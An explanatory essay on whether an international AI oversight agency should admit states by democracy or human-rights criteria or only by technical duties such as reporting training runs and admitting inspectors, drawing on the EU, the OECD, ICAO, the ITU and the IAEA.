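# Political and Human-Rights Criteria or Technical Conditions for Joining an International AI Body

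## The question and the kinds of entry condition

International organisations set their own rules about which states may join. Some admit any government that signs the founding treaty. Others first look at how the applicant runs its country. The European Union applies the Copenhagen criteria, which include democracy and the rule of law, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich market economies, looks for what it calls like-mindedness. Governments and researchers now propose international bodies to oversee artificial intelligence (AI), and whoever drafts the charter of such a body will have to decide which states may join. The drafters could require a state to be a democracy, or to accept limits on AI surveillance, before it joins. Or they could impose only duties that concern AI itself, such as reporting large training runs and admitting inspectors, which an authoritarian government such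 as China's could also accept.

### One agency and four applicants

The kind of body at issue does not exist yet, but political leaders have begun to ask for one. In September 2026, twenty-two leaders and ministers signed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The signatories urged UN member states to explore "an international institution, able to set standards, enable verification" and bring states together when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. Verification means checking whether a state keeps a commitment, by instruments, inspections, records or people. Norway's prime minister and the foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) both signed. The published list has no one from India, China or the United States, though it remains open to leaders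 of other countries.

Suppose that this institution now exists as an agency whose inspectors may enter data centres and read the records of training runs, and that Norway, India, the UAE and China apply to join.

A political criterion concerns how a government holds and uses power. The usual examples are free elections and independent courts. Norway passes easily, while China, a one-party state, and the UAE, a federation of hereditary monarchies, fail. India holds competitive elections, but scholars who score regimes disagree about whether it is still a full democracy, so whether it passes would depend on whose scores the agency used.

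A human-rights criterion concerns how a state treats people, whatever its form of government. For an AI body, the obvious candidate is a limit on surveillance, such as a ban on scanning faces in public places to track whole populations. China would currently fail any strict version, and the UAE probably would too. India might also fail, even though it would pass a test based on elections, because its police forces use facial recognition widely.

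A technical condition concerns only AI systems and their oversight. For example, the agency might require each member to report training runs above a certain size and to let inspectors in. All four applicants can meet this condition because it only requires their governments to agree to do these things, though they may not keep the agreement.

These conditions often go together, but the exceptions are large enough that a drafter can't rely on one as a stand-in for the others. Courts and newspapers do make secret surveillance harder to sustain, yet the US National Security Agency collected the phone records of millions of Americans in bulk for years, under elected presidents of both parties. And from 1988 the Soviet Union, still a one-party state, let American inspectors live beside a missile factory at Votkinsk under a treaty on intermediate-range missiles. An agency that tested only for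 elections would have learned little about the American surveillance or the Soviet willingness to accept inspectors.

Applicants can also be sorted without regard to regime type or conduct. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) compares four ways to choose who attends the AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in 2023: the host picks, fixed criteria decide, a core group attends along with guests the host invites, or everyone may come. It recommends a core track on advanced AI and a wider track for other countries. Its suggested criteria for the core include a country's AI capabilities, its legal authority over leading developers, its pool of experts and its regulation of AI. The list is open to additions but does not include regime type. The capability criteria would nearly reverse the result of a democracy test, since China would enter the core while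 Norway, which has no frontier developer, might well be a guest.

### What an entry condition can do

Drafters may want an entry condition for quite different reasons, and the same sentence in a charter can serve several of them.

The simplest reason for an entry condition is to select states that already comply. If the agency admits only governments with a good record on surveillance, it has fewer violations to look for, and its members can share sensitive material with less worry. But this doesn't change how any member behaves, since a country like Norway would join and carry on as before.

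A condition can also lead a state to reform in order to get in. This works only if the rulers value membership more than what they would have to give up, which depends heavily on the kind of condition. The UAE's government might conceivably give up some police use of facial recognition in return for assured access to advanced chips and models. It is very hard to imagine the ruling families giving up their thrones for the same access. Admitting inspectors would be a smaller concession than either, at least if the inspectors kept to the data centres.

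Some conditions mainly signal what the body stands for. The founders could use a democracy clause in the charter to show citizens, companies and other governments what sort of AI they wanted to encourage, even if the clause never led an applicant to reform. The signal weakens each time the members make an exception.

The remaining use is to exclude a rival. Members may choose a criterion because they know who will fail it. The wording alone will seldom reveal this motive, and how members treat friendly states is better evidence. If the agency had a democracy rule but admitted the UAE as a useful partner and rejected China, the rule would be serving to exclude China. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) draws on political scientist John Ruggie's classic definition of multilateral cooperation as coordination among three or more states by "generalized"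 principles that cover a whole class of actions. A criterion applied only to opponents would not meet that definition.

Using an entry condition to induce reform conflicts with using it to exclude a government. A government will accept the burdens of reform only if it believes that reform would get it in, and it has no reason to believe this if the members chose the condition to keep it out.

### Conditions of entry and duties of members

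A state must meet a condition of entry before it joins, whereas a duty of membership applies for as long as it belongs. The same requirement can take either form. For example, the body could require China to end mass facial recognition before joining, or admit China on a promise to phase it out over ten years as a member.

The timing of a condition is important because the body has more leverage over a state before admitting it than after. Before admission, the body can withhold the membership that the state wants. Afterwards, the state has a seat and usually a vote, and the other members' main remaining threat is to suspend it. That threat is hard to use in an agency with inspectors, because suspending a member over its treatment of dissidents could also end inspections of the data centres that the agency was set up to monitor.

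A political criterion that applies only at entry has a further weakness, since an elected government can dismantle its courts the year after it joins. Technical conditions mostly avoid this problem because applicants accept continuing duties and inspectors return to check compliance. Without those inspections, technical conditions have the same weakness, because a member has only promised to comply.

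### The case for each side

The argument for technical conditions alone is that they would let the agency cover more of the places where dangerous AI could be built. Dangerous systems will come from wherever the most capable developers and the largest data centres are, and some of those places are not democracies. A state outside the agency owes it no reports and admits no inspectors. Its absence may also tempt members to cheat, because a member that slows down for safety falls behind a non-member that does not. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, made a related point in September 2026. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports his warning that voluntary pauses would not address the problem if they were "isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied". In November he said that two countries and a limited number of companies had the ability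 to turn AI into weapons, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). The report does not name the two countries, but they are almost certainly the United States and China. An agency whose charter excluded one of them would cover perhaps half of the danger he described.

The opposing worry is that membership would legitimise repression, or even equip it. A seat on a respected international body gives a government standing, and it can point to that seat when critics raise its treatment of minorities. The practical help may matter more. Members of an AI agency would presumably share methods for testing models and controlling their behaviour, and some schemes would also share computing power. A technique that stops a model from explaining how to make a nerve agent can also stop it from discussing a massacre that the government denies. Computing power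 used to train a medical model can later run a surveillance camera network. On this view, democracies that admit China on technical terms alone would be supplying its police.

Both arguments rest on unproved assumptions. The coverage argument assumes that China would join on technical terms and then comply; if it joined without complying, the agency would cover no more than if China had stayed out. The repression argument assumes that exclusion denies a government something it could not get elsewhere, which is doubtful for a country with strong AI developers of its own. The strength of each argument also depends on what the agency provides to its members. If it only inspects, an autocracy gains little from joining beyond some prestige, and the coverage argument looks strong. If it distributes chips, models or research, the repression argument has far more force, and drafters might reasonably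 want a human-rights criterion for those benefits even if they wanted none for the inspections.

### Where things stand in December 2026

No international AI body has the power to inspect a laboratory or a data centre. The existing forums, declarations and proposals require little of governments that join. None of the initiatives below has a democracy test, and neither does WAICO, the AI organisation that China launched in Shanghai in July 2026, or Pax Silica, a US-led grouping on AI supply chains. This is limited evidence of what founders would require in a stronger body. They have little reason to restrict membership when a body gives its members no secrets and has no inspectors, but they might be more selective about an agency that had both.

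The United Nations' AI initiatives are the most open to participation. Its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is a group of experts that assesses the evidence. UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'* quotes the panel's June 2026 warning that AI could "cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious users". Governments, companies, academics and civil society groups attended the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, which GDN Online reported was not intended to produce a treaty. Guterres told the Security Council in November that the dialogue gives every country a voice and the panel gives all of them the same evidence, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He also said that 111 of the countries at the July dialogue had never before joined any discussion on AI, according to allAfrica.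 That is a real change, since Natorski found that only a few states took part continuously in the most significant efforts up to mid-2025.

The UN does treat human rights as a standard for AI technology. The United Nations' *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, the published text of Guterres's opening remarks, lists them with safety and transparency as things that must govern AI's development. A government with a poor human-rights record may still attend the Dialogue.

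Guterres went further on 23 November, at an AI safety summit that the UN and Barbados held in Bridgetown. He called on member states to begin discussing a framework for managing AI risks, with common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent oversight of advanced models. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) adds that he wanted states to develop it within a year. He addressed the call to all UN members and attached no entry condition. In his view, the UN has the legitimacy to lead because the whole world has a seat there. EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that he also left room for national approaches to differ. That should make it easier for very different governments to sign. But he leaves office at the end of December, so the one-year deadline will come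 during his successor's term.

Britain is trying a smaller room. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails for it:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
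- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The announcement contains no rule on who may join. Burnham did say that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public", but he can hardly have meant this as a political criterion for joining the compact, since China and Saudi Arabia both belong to the G20. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in September he had offered Britain as an "honest broker" of a global agreement. Of the four applicants to the imaginary agency, India and China are G20 members and would take part from the start under this route, while Norway and the UAE are not members and would need an invitation.

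The Paris Call for AI safety and security, which President Emmanuel Macron of France launched on 9 November, is a declaration open to both governments and companies. Signers commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to sharing information about serious incidents, and the developers among them promise mechanisms to shut their models down. The text does not mention "democracy" or "human rights" and sets no test for signers. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Bahrain is a monarchy whose king appoints the government, so the declaration is open in practice as well as on paper. Nine companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, India, Google and Meta are not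 on the list, though no rule kept them out. Their absence is a reason for caution about the coverage argument, because a government may have other obstacles to joining even when there are no political criteria.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the call lacks enforcement power. Macron seems to want to add some. In a video message to the Bridgetown summit, he said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed, and he argued that access to markets should depend on agreeing to the principles. A technical condition would then carry a commercial penalty, which could affect a developer in California or Hangzhou whether or not its own government had signed anything.

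## The European Union and the OECD: entry by political criteria

The European Union (EU) has the best-known political test for entry, and researchers have probably studied its effects more closely than those of any other. The European Council, where the heads of the member governments meet, agreed on the test in Copenhagen in June 1993, when the formerly communist countries of central and eastern Europe were hoping to join. A candidate must have stable institutions that safeguard democracy, human rights and the rule of law, and it must respect and protect its minorities (European Council, 1993). It also needs a functioning market economy that can withstand competition inside the Union. The test combines political and human-rights criteria, so an elected government that mistreats a minority should fail.

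The conclusions had no legal force of their own. The Treaty of Amsterdam wrote the political part into EU law in 1999, and the current version is in Articles 2 and 49 of the Treaty on European Union. Article 2 lists the Union's values, such as democracy, the rule of law and human rights, including minority rights. Under Article 49, any European state that respects these values and is committed to promoting them may apply.

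The European Commission, the EU's executive, assesses each candidate in a yearly report, but the member governments judge whether it has met the criteria. All of them must agree to admit it, the European Parliament must consent, and every member state must ratify the accession treaty. A candidate can therefore meet the criteria and still have to wait because of a dispute with one member. Greece blocked the start of talks with Macedonia from 2009 because it objected to the country's name (Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier 2017, *The Europeanization of Eastern Europe*).

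### Like-mindedness at the OECD

The OECD's founding convention contains no political test. Its Council, on which every member government sits, may invite any government that is prepared to take on the obligations of membership, and the decision must be unanimous. In 2004 a working group under Japan's ambassador, Seiichiro Noboru, tried to give the Council something firmer to go on. Noboru (2004), in *A Strategy for Enlargement and Outreach*, proposed four criteria:

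- Like-mindedness: the candidate broadly shares the members' values.
- Significant player: its policies matter to the members, or it can contribute across the main OECD committees.
- Mutual benefit: the organisation gains from its entry, as well as the candidate.
- Global considerations: its entry suits the overall balance of the membership, including the balance between regions.

The group agreed on two fundamental criteria for like-mindedness: a market-based economy and democratic principles. Others, including human rights and the rule of law, had only partial support, and Noboru conceded that no single definition had everyone's backing.

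The OECD seeks like-minded members because it has no formal sanctions and relies largely on peer review, in which officials examine one another's policies and publish what they find. Noboru argued that only countries with well-entrenched democratic principles could add much to that process. He was less sure about rule-making, where he thought national interests might matter more than shared values. By the same reasoning, an AI body that depended on frank discussion among regulators would have a better case for a political criterion than one that set rules and sent inspectors.

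Noboru wanted the Council to turn the criteria into concrete rules, but it never did. Davis (2016), in *More than Just a Rich Country Club*, explains that vague criteria suited the members because none of them had to give up its position. European governments wanted an explicit requirement of democracy and a market economy, while Japan, Canada and Australia insisted on the criterion of significant players because they hoped to bring in large emerging economies. The United States wanted to keep the organisation small but also wanted Israel to join.

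Under the OECD's *Framework for the Consideration of Prospective Members* (2017), the Council still has discretion in applying the four criteria, which have no order of priority, and it decides on the basis of "Members' judgement". The secretariat gives the Council evidence on each candidate's values, using indicators such as the World Justice Project's rule-of-law scores and Transparency International's corruption index. None of the suggested indicators is mainly a measure of elections. The framework also names China as one of five Key Partners with which the OECD seeks closer ties "with a view to possible membership", though the OECD has never opened accession talks with China. The OECD's *Resolution of the Council on the Opening of Accession Discussions with Indonesia* (2023) cites the same four criteria.

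The OECD has applied the criterion of like-mindedness differently at different times. Portugal under António Salazar and Spain under Francisco Franco were founding members in 1961, and the OECD kept Greece and Turkey as members when their armies later took power. Mexico joined in May 1994, months before elections that observers saw as a step towards only partial democracy.

Davis tested this history statistically by estimating how soon each of 150 countries would join the OECD between 1961 and 2011, allowing for income, trade openness and location in Europe. At any given time, a formal ally of the United States was about 2.3 times as likely to join as a comparable country without such an alliance. Democracy made no clear difference at first, but its effect grew over time. When she looked only at the fifteen countries that joined after 1961, democracy again helped, though the sample is small.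 For much of the Cold War, then, whether a country counted as "like-minded" depended more on its alignment with the United States than on whether it was democratic.

### Russia's candidacy

Russia applied to join the OECD in 1996. The members opened talks in May 2007, even though Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, had already moved Russia into its lowest category, "Not Free". Progress was slow, partly because of state involvement in the economy, and by June 2013 Russia had completed five of 22 required reviews, according to PanARMENIAN.Net's *OECD halts accession talks with Russia* (2014).

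On 12 March 2014, with Russian forces in control of Crimea, the OECD Council postponed Russia's accession process "for the time being". The Council gave no reason in the statement, which the Kyiv Post's *Organization for Economic Cooperation and Development suspends Russian accession process* (2014) quotes, but members also agreed to work more closely with Ukraine. On 25 February 2022, the day after Russia began its full-scale invasion, the OECD (2022) announced that the Council had formally terminated the process. On 8 March, the OECD (2022) announced in a further statement that the Council had suspended Russia and Belarus from OECD bodies.

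Russia's candidacy for OECD membership ended because of its attacks on Ukraine, rather than the decline of its elections. The prospect of membership did not restrain Russia in 2014 or 2022. The OECD was at least able to act, because it lost little by going without Russia.

### Whether the criteria change states

A political criterion can keep undemocratic states out without making any of them democratic. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier proposed the external incentives model to explain when such a criterion also leads states to reform. In this model, a government complies if the reward outweighs the domestic drawbacks of complying. Compliance is more likely when the conditions are clear and the reward is large and comes early. The government must also believe that the EU will admit the country if it complies and refuse it otherwise. For political conditions, the most important drawback is the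 risk of losing power.

*Governance by conditionality* summarises the first evidence on the EU's membership conditions, which came from comparative case studies of many policy areas and candidate countries. Before the EU offered membership, governments in central and eastern Europe adopted its rules selectively. Afterwards, the offer became their main reason for adopting them. In 1997 the EU left Slovakia out of the first group of eastern candidates to start membership talks because of how Prime Minister Vladimír Mečiar was governing. Mečiar did not reform, but he lost office after the 1998 election, and his successors met the conditions. The pressure worked through Slovak voters and rival parties, so it could not work the same way in a one-party state.

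Case studies of candidates can mislead, since these countries might have become democratic anyway as they grew richer. Schimmelfennig and Scholtz (2007), in *EU Democracy Promotion in the European Neighborhood*, therefore compared 36 countries in eastern Europe and around the Mediterranean, including many with no prospect of joining. For each year, they scored each country's political rights from 0 to 6 using Freedom House's ratings, and coded the size and credibility of the EU's offer. They also controlled for economic development and for cross-border ties such as trade. In the published version, which covers 1988 to 2004, Schimmelfennig and Scholtz (2008) report strong effects on democracy where the EU offered membership. Lesser offers, such as partnership and cooperation agreements, had no reliable effect. This is also a reason to doubt how much the EU can achieve through human-rights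 clauses in agreements with countries that will never join.

OECD membership offers less than EU membership. Non-members can already read most OECD reports, so they mainly gain standing by joining, and sometimes cheaper credit. Under the banking rules of the 1990s, loans to OECD governments counted as free of risk, which lowered borrowing costs for Mexico and South Korea. The reforms that Davis traces in Japan and Mexico were economic, such as opening shipping to foreign companies. India and Brazil, both democracies, long chose to stay out because their leaders valued their standing among developing countries more than membership. Brazil later sought to join, and in January 2022 the OECD took the first step in accession talks with it and five other countries.

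Turkey offers a test of the promise to admit. It reformed at first, and the EU opened negotiations in 2005. But between 2005 and 2010, more than half of Europeans in EU surveys opposed Turkish membership even if Turkey met the conditions. Austria and France announced referendums on its entry, and Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier found about half of the negotiating chapters frozen in 2017. Turkish democracy improved while membership looked possible and declined once it no longer did. This timing fits the model, though domestic politics surely contributed to the decline too.

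Georgia is a more recent example of how political risks at home can deter a government from meeting the EU's criteria. Georgia signed an association agreement with the EU in 2014 and became a candidate in December 2023. The next year, its government passed a law against "foreign influence" that the EU had warned would block accession, then put off accession talks until the end of 2028. Membership was popular with Georgians, but the ruling party evidently feared losing power more than it wanted to join.

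Countries may also stop meeting the political criteria after they join. Governments in Hungary from 2010 and Poland from 2015 weakened the checks on their own power. Article 7 of the EU treaty allows the other members to suspend some of an offender's rights, but all of them must first agree that a serious and persistent breach exists, so Hungary and Poland could protect each other. By contrast, Romania's government backed down when EU leaders objected to the way it was trying to remove an unpopular president. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier point out that it did not need to win this dispute to stay in power.

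The same countries followed the rules of the single market much better. From 2008 to 2015, most of the new members received fewer formal warnings from the Commission for breaking EU law than most of the old ones, with Poland as the main exception. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier had expected from their model that compliance would slip in all areas. They note that the Commission can take a government to court over such rules and that the court can impose fines. The EU has since tried to use money to defend the rule of law as well. In December 2022, the member governments suspended about €6.3 billion of Hungary's EU funding under a newer regulation that doesn't require a unanimous vote. This suggests that members of an AI body may keep to specific duties, backed by regular checks and penalties, for longer than they keep a promise to remain democratic.

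### Organisations made up mostly of democracies

The EU might be a special case, because no other organisation offers so much. In *Democracy from Above* (2005), the political scientist Jon Pevehouse studied a wider range of regional organisations, using statistics from 1950 onwards and case studies. He found that states were more likely to become democratic if they belonged to regional organisations composed mostly of democracies, and that new democracies that joined such organisations were more likely to last. He argued that democratic members could put pressure on an authoritarian government, and that membership could reassure army officers and business owners who feared what a new democracy might do to them.

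Paraguay came under this pressure in 1996, when the army chief, Lino Oviedo, tried to force the elected president out. Brazil and Argentina warned that the country would lose its place in Mercosur, the South American trade bloc, after a coup, and the president stayed in office. Paraguay depended heavily on both neighbours, and such leverage would be hard to reproduce in a worldwide AI agency. Admitting China would also make the agency's membership less democratic, and Pevehouse's findings suggest this would weaken any such effect on the other members.

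Selection is a serious problem for all of this research. States choose which organisations to join, and organisations choose which states to admit, so members may differ from non-members because of what they were like before joining. Davis makes this point about the OECD and cites later work by Edward Mansfield and Pevehouse in which democracy itself leads states to join international organisations. Controls for wealth and trade don't remove the problem, because they can't measure how much a government already wanted to reform.

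Turkey's reversal partly answers this objection, since the same country changed direction as the offer of membership became less believable. But the objection is strongest for secure dictatorships, the kind of state that matters here. Every eastern candidate had abandoned one-party rule before the leaders met in Copenhagen. Franco's Spain is a closer parallel. It asked the European Community (the EU's forerunner) for an association in 1962, and the Community would not offer it a path to membership. The OECD had admitted Spain the year before. Neither decision brought democracy, and Franco ruled until he died in 1975. So the research supports the claim that an offer of membership can push a wavering government further toward democracy, but it gives very little reason to think that an offer can democratize a secure dictatorship.

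### The same conditions applied to China

Political criteria have worked when the reward was very large, the threat to refuse entry was credible and the applicant's government could comply without losing power. An AI body would have trouble meeting any of these conditions with China.

EU members get access to a huge market, subsidies and a vote on common laws. An AI agency could offer shared testing methods and some prestige, which is closer to what the OECD offers. Advanced chips are probably the most valuable thing the agency's members could add, and the United States has restricted their sale to China since 2022. But China has its own frontier developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, and its government is paying to replace foreign chips with domestic ones, so access to foreign chips may become less valuable. The chips could also run the surveillance that a human-rights criterion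 was meant to limit.

China has made large concessions to join an organisation before. It cut tariffs and rewrote many of its trade laws to enter the World Trade Organization in 2001, after fifteen years of negotiation. The reward was enormous, the conditions were almost entirely economic, and the Communist Party gave up no political power to get in.

A threat to refuse China membership would be hard to believe, because carrying it out would hurt the existing members. When Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier wrote, the EU accounted for almost 75 percent of the Western Balkan countries' trade, while those countries supplied around one percent of the EU's imports. The EU could therefore keep them waiting with little harm to itself. An AI agency that turned China away, by contrast, would have no inspectors in one of the two countries where frontier AI is most advanced, and Chinese negotiators would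 know it. In the model, a threat to refuse is also weaker when someone else offers similar benefits on easier terms, and China already leads its own AI organisation, WAICO.

The promise to admit China would be nearly as doubtful. If each member's parliament had to approve new entrants, China could reasonably expect members to raise new objections after each reform, as EU members did with Turkey.

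Conditions that threaten a government's survival in office are the hardest to meet. Free elections could end the Chinese Communist Party's rule, and no supply of chips would make up for that. A limit on surveillance would threaten the party much more if it stopped the police from tracking dissidents than if it covered only one practice, such as scanning faces in public places. China might well refuse to admit inspectors to its data centres because doing so would put commercial and military secrets at risk, but admitting them would not require the party to risk its hold on power.

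The agency would be somewhat more likely to win a limit on surveillance, though not free elections, from a state such as the UAE, which buys its most advanced chips from American companies. The agency could refuse to admit such a state without losing the ability to monitor much frontier development, so the threat of refusal would be more believable, and access to the chips would be a substantial reward.

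## ICAO, the ITU and the IAEA: technical agencies open to any government

China belongs to three agencies in the UN system whose treaties set no conditions on how members govern themselves. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets safety and navigation standards for international flights. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) coordinates radio frequencies and satellite orbits and publishes technical standards for networks. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes civil nuclear technology and sends inspectors to check that governments are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Scholars call them functional agencies because their founders built each one around a practical task rather than shared politics.

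The IAEA and ICAO are popular models for an AI agency. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that three founders of OpenAI proposed an agency like the IAEA for superintelligence in 2023, and that others suggested copying ICAO.

### The admission rules

ICAO's founding treaty, the Chicago Convention of December 1944, set different entry rules for states depending on their part in the Second World War. In the text printed in the United Nations Treaty Series (1948), Article 91 let the signatories ratify, and Article 92 opened the treaty to other UN members, states associated with them and neutrals. Under Article 93, all other states, mostly the defeated Axis powers, needed four-fifths of the votes in ICAO's Assembly, where every member sits, as well as the UN's approval and the consent of any country they had attacked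 during the war. A neutral dictatorship could therefore join by notifying the US government, while Italy needed its former enemies' approval even though it had removed Mussolini.

The Soviet Union could also have joined ICAO, but it recalled its delegates while they were on their way to Chicago. It was protesting the presence of Spain, Portugal and Switzerland, and it stayed out until 1970.

Article 2 of the ITU Constitution refers to "the principle of universality". Any UN member can join by acceding to the ITU's treaties, and a state outside the UN needs the approval of two-thirds of the ITU's members.

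The IAEA's rule is a little more demanding. Under Article IV of the IAEA Statute, the Board of Governors recommends an applicant and the General Conference of all members approves it. Both must find that the state is able and willing to carry out its obligations, with "due consideration" to whether it will act in accordance with the purposes and principles of the UN Charter. The Charter does not mention democracy, but one of its purposes is to promote respect for human rights, so one could argue that the rule includes a human-rights criterion. The members have not read it that way, since they admitted North Korea in 1974.

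Joining the IAEA doesn't commit a state to full inspection. That duty comes from a separate agreement, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which states without nuclear weapons accept IAEA safeguards (accounting checks and inspections) on all their nuclear material. India, Pakistan and Israel belong to the IAEA but not to the treaty. An AI agency could copy this arrangement, with easy membership and a separate agreement on inspections, but the states of most concern might then join without accepting inspections.

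### Mitrany's theory and his critics

David Mitrany, a Romanian-born scholar working in Britain, set out the classic argument for such agencies in *A Working Peace System* (1943). He distrusted plans for world government or federation because states would have to agree on a constitution before they could do anything together. He proposed starting with specific tasks, each of which would determine which countries needed to take part and how much authority they had to share. Railways, for example, could be run continent by continent, but aviation and broadcasting needed a worldwide body. Mitrany hoped that people who worked together on enough of these tasks would care less about frontiers, and that war would become harder to start.

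On this view, the relevant question is whether the task can be done without the applicant, regardless of whether the applicant is a democracy.

Mitrany's critics doubted that governments would leave technical work alone. In *Swords into Plowshares* (1956), the American political scientist Inis Claude asked whether such work could stay clear of political conflict long enough to have the effects Mitrany hoped for. Ernst Haas, who studied the International Labour Organization for *Beyond the Nation-State* (1964), argued that technical questions cannot be separated from power, because experts and officials bring their governments' interests to them. Haas still thought cooperation could grow, but only where governments and organised groups expected to benefit from it.

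The agencies' history gives some support to both sides. Their members have mostly kept politics out of admission decisions but have acted on political concerns in other ways.

### Franco's Spain, 1946 to 1950

Spain stayed formally neutral in the Second World War. It signed the Chicago Convention, ratified it on 5 March 1947 and met every condition in the treaty. The difficulty came from the UN, where members regarded Franco's government as a surviving ally of Hitler.

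In December 1946 the UN General Assembly recommended, in *Relations of Members of the United Nations with Spain*, that UN-linked agencies debar Spain until it had "a new and acceptable government". The members wanted a government that rested on the consent of the governed, respected freedom of speech, religion and assembly, and promptly held a free election. This political criterion was as explicit as the one the European Union adopted in 1993, and it applied to agencies that dealt with air routes and postage.

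The UN could also make ICAO comply through the agreement the two organisations were about to sign on how they would work together. Poland proposed that the UN approve this agreement only if Spain was not a member of ICAO. According to the UN General Assembly committee report *Relations with Specialized Agencies and Approval of Agreements with Specialized Agencies* (1946), delegates preferred a milder proposal from Chile, which required ICAO to comply with any Assembly decision about Franco's Spain. The Assembly approved the agreements on those terms by 44 votes to none, with five abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Agreements with specialized agencies*, 1946). The draft agreement also gave the UN a right to recommend that ICAO reject applicants that fell under Article 93.

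In May 1947, ICAO's first Assembly approved a new Article 93 bis, published in the UK Treaty Series' *Protocol relating to an Amendment to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1961). Under the article, a state automatically loses its ICAO membership if the UN General Assembly recommends barring its government from UN agencies, or if the UN expels it, unless the General Assembly recommends otherwise. The state can return with the approval of the General Assembly and a majority of ICAO's Council, which governs the agency between Assemblies.

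The amendment needed 28 ratifications and did not receive the last until 20 March 1961. Spain therefore had to leave in 1947 under a rule not yet in force. Three days after approving the rule, the same Assembly admitted Italy. The Northern Advocate's *Italy Admitted To Membership Of ICAO* (1947) adds that Peru's delegates offered to resign because they had voted to oust Spain when their foreign ministry wanted them to abstain.

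The criterion was also applied selectively. Salazar's Portugal, also a dictatorship, had ratified the convention a week before Spain and kept its place. Poland, which had pressed hardest for Spain's removal, held a rigged election in January 1947.

Some members soon complained about the practical effects of excluding Spain. Australia's prime minister, Ben Chifley, called the exclusion "anomalous" in *Chifley to Evatt* (1947), a cable to his foreign minister, because members' airlines were still flying to and over Spain. Keeping Spain out of the body that standardised air safety did nothing to protect passengers on those flights. Ireland's top foreign ministry official was blunter in his *Confidential circular from Frederick H. Boland to all heads of missions* (1947), calling the policy dangerous in practice and hypocritical in principle. He claimed that many delegates who had to support it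 in public applauded the Irish position in private.

Australia then tried to exempt technical agencies from the ban. The Australian Delegation, United Nations (1947), reported that most Latin American states and the whole Soviet group strongly opposed any relaxation. But support for the ban was slipping. Later that month, the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1947), cabled that a paragraph reaffirming the ban had failed despite a vote of 29 to 16 in favour, with seven abstentions. It would have reached the required two-thirds majority if one opponent had switched sides.

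The General Assembly lifted the ban on 4 November 1950. Its resolution, *Relations of States Members and specialized agencies with Spain* (1950), called the agencies "technical and largely non-political" and let them decide whether Spain's participation would help their work. The vote was 38 to 10 with 12 abstentions, according to the US State Department's *Editorial Note*, and the United States voted in favour. The journal note *International Civil Aviation Organization* (1951) reports that Spain had already sent a delegation to Montreal to arrange its entry.

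Franco had met none of the conditions set in 1946, but the Cold War had since made a firmly anti-communist dictator useful to Washington. The members stated the principle of technical neutrality most clearly when most of them had a political reason to want Spain back.

### South Africa: members without a voice

The ITU came closer to applying a human-rights criterion to apartheid South Africa, because other states objected to its government's treatment of the black majority. The ITU's treaties had no procedure for expelling a member, but in 1965 delegates at its main conference voted to exclude the South African delegation from that meeting, and in 1973 they extended the exclusion to all ITU conferences and meetings. South Africa formally remained a member, and its international telephone and radio links kept working. It resumed its place in 1994, after its first election open to all races.

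The IAEA's Statute reserves seats on its Board for the states most advanced in nuclear technology, including the leading state in each region. South Africa had the strongest technical claim in Africa and held a seat from the agency's early years. In 1977 the Board gave the seat to Egypt. Two years later the General Conference rejected the credentials of South Africa's delegates, though the country remained a member.

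South Africa, which had not yet joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, was secretly building nuclear weapons at the time, and losing the seat did not stop it. The government gave up the bombs around 1990, when the Cold War and the fighting in Angola were ending and it was preparing to negotiate with its opponents at home. It then joined the treaty and let IAEA inspectors in.

An AI agency could do the same by taking away a repressive member's vote or governing board seat while still holding it to its reporting and inspection duties. Suspension would end the inspections, but this approach would let them continue, provided that the member didn't leave in response. South Africa's case is weak evidence on that point, because the IAEA had few inspections there to lose.

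### Russia's Council seat

ICAO elects its 36-seat Council every three years, and the first group of seats goes to "states of chief importance in air transport". In October 2022, seven months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, eleven states ran in that group. Russia got 80 of the 86 votes it needed in the secret ballot, FlightGlobal reported, while each of the other ten got at least 147.

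European governments gave a technical reason for opposing Russia's re-election to the ICAO council. After sanctions cut its airlines off from foreign leasing companies, Russia had put leased aircraft on its own register while they were still registered abroad, and the Chicago Convention forbids dual registration. "This is not about politics," the EU's transport commissioner, Adina Vălean, said before the vote, as quoted in ch-aviation's *Russia loses ICAO governing council re-election bid*. Russia ran again in 2025 and got 87 of the 93 votes it needed, according to GDN Online's *Moscow fails to win back UN aviation council seat in rebuke*. This time Lithuania's transport minister gave both political and technical reasons, objecting to Russia as an aggressor and to its repeated violations of aviation rules, according to the Ministry of Transport and Communications' *Russia blocked from ICAO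 Council*.

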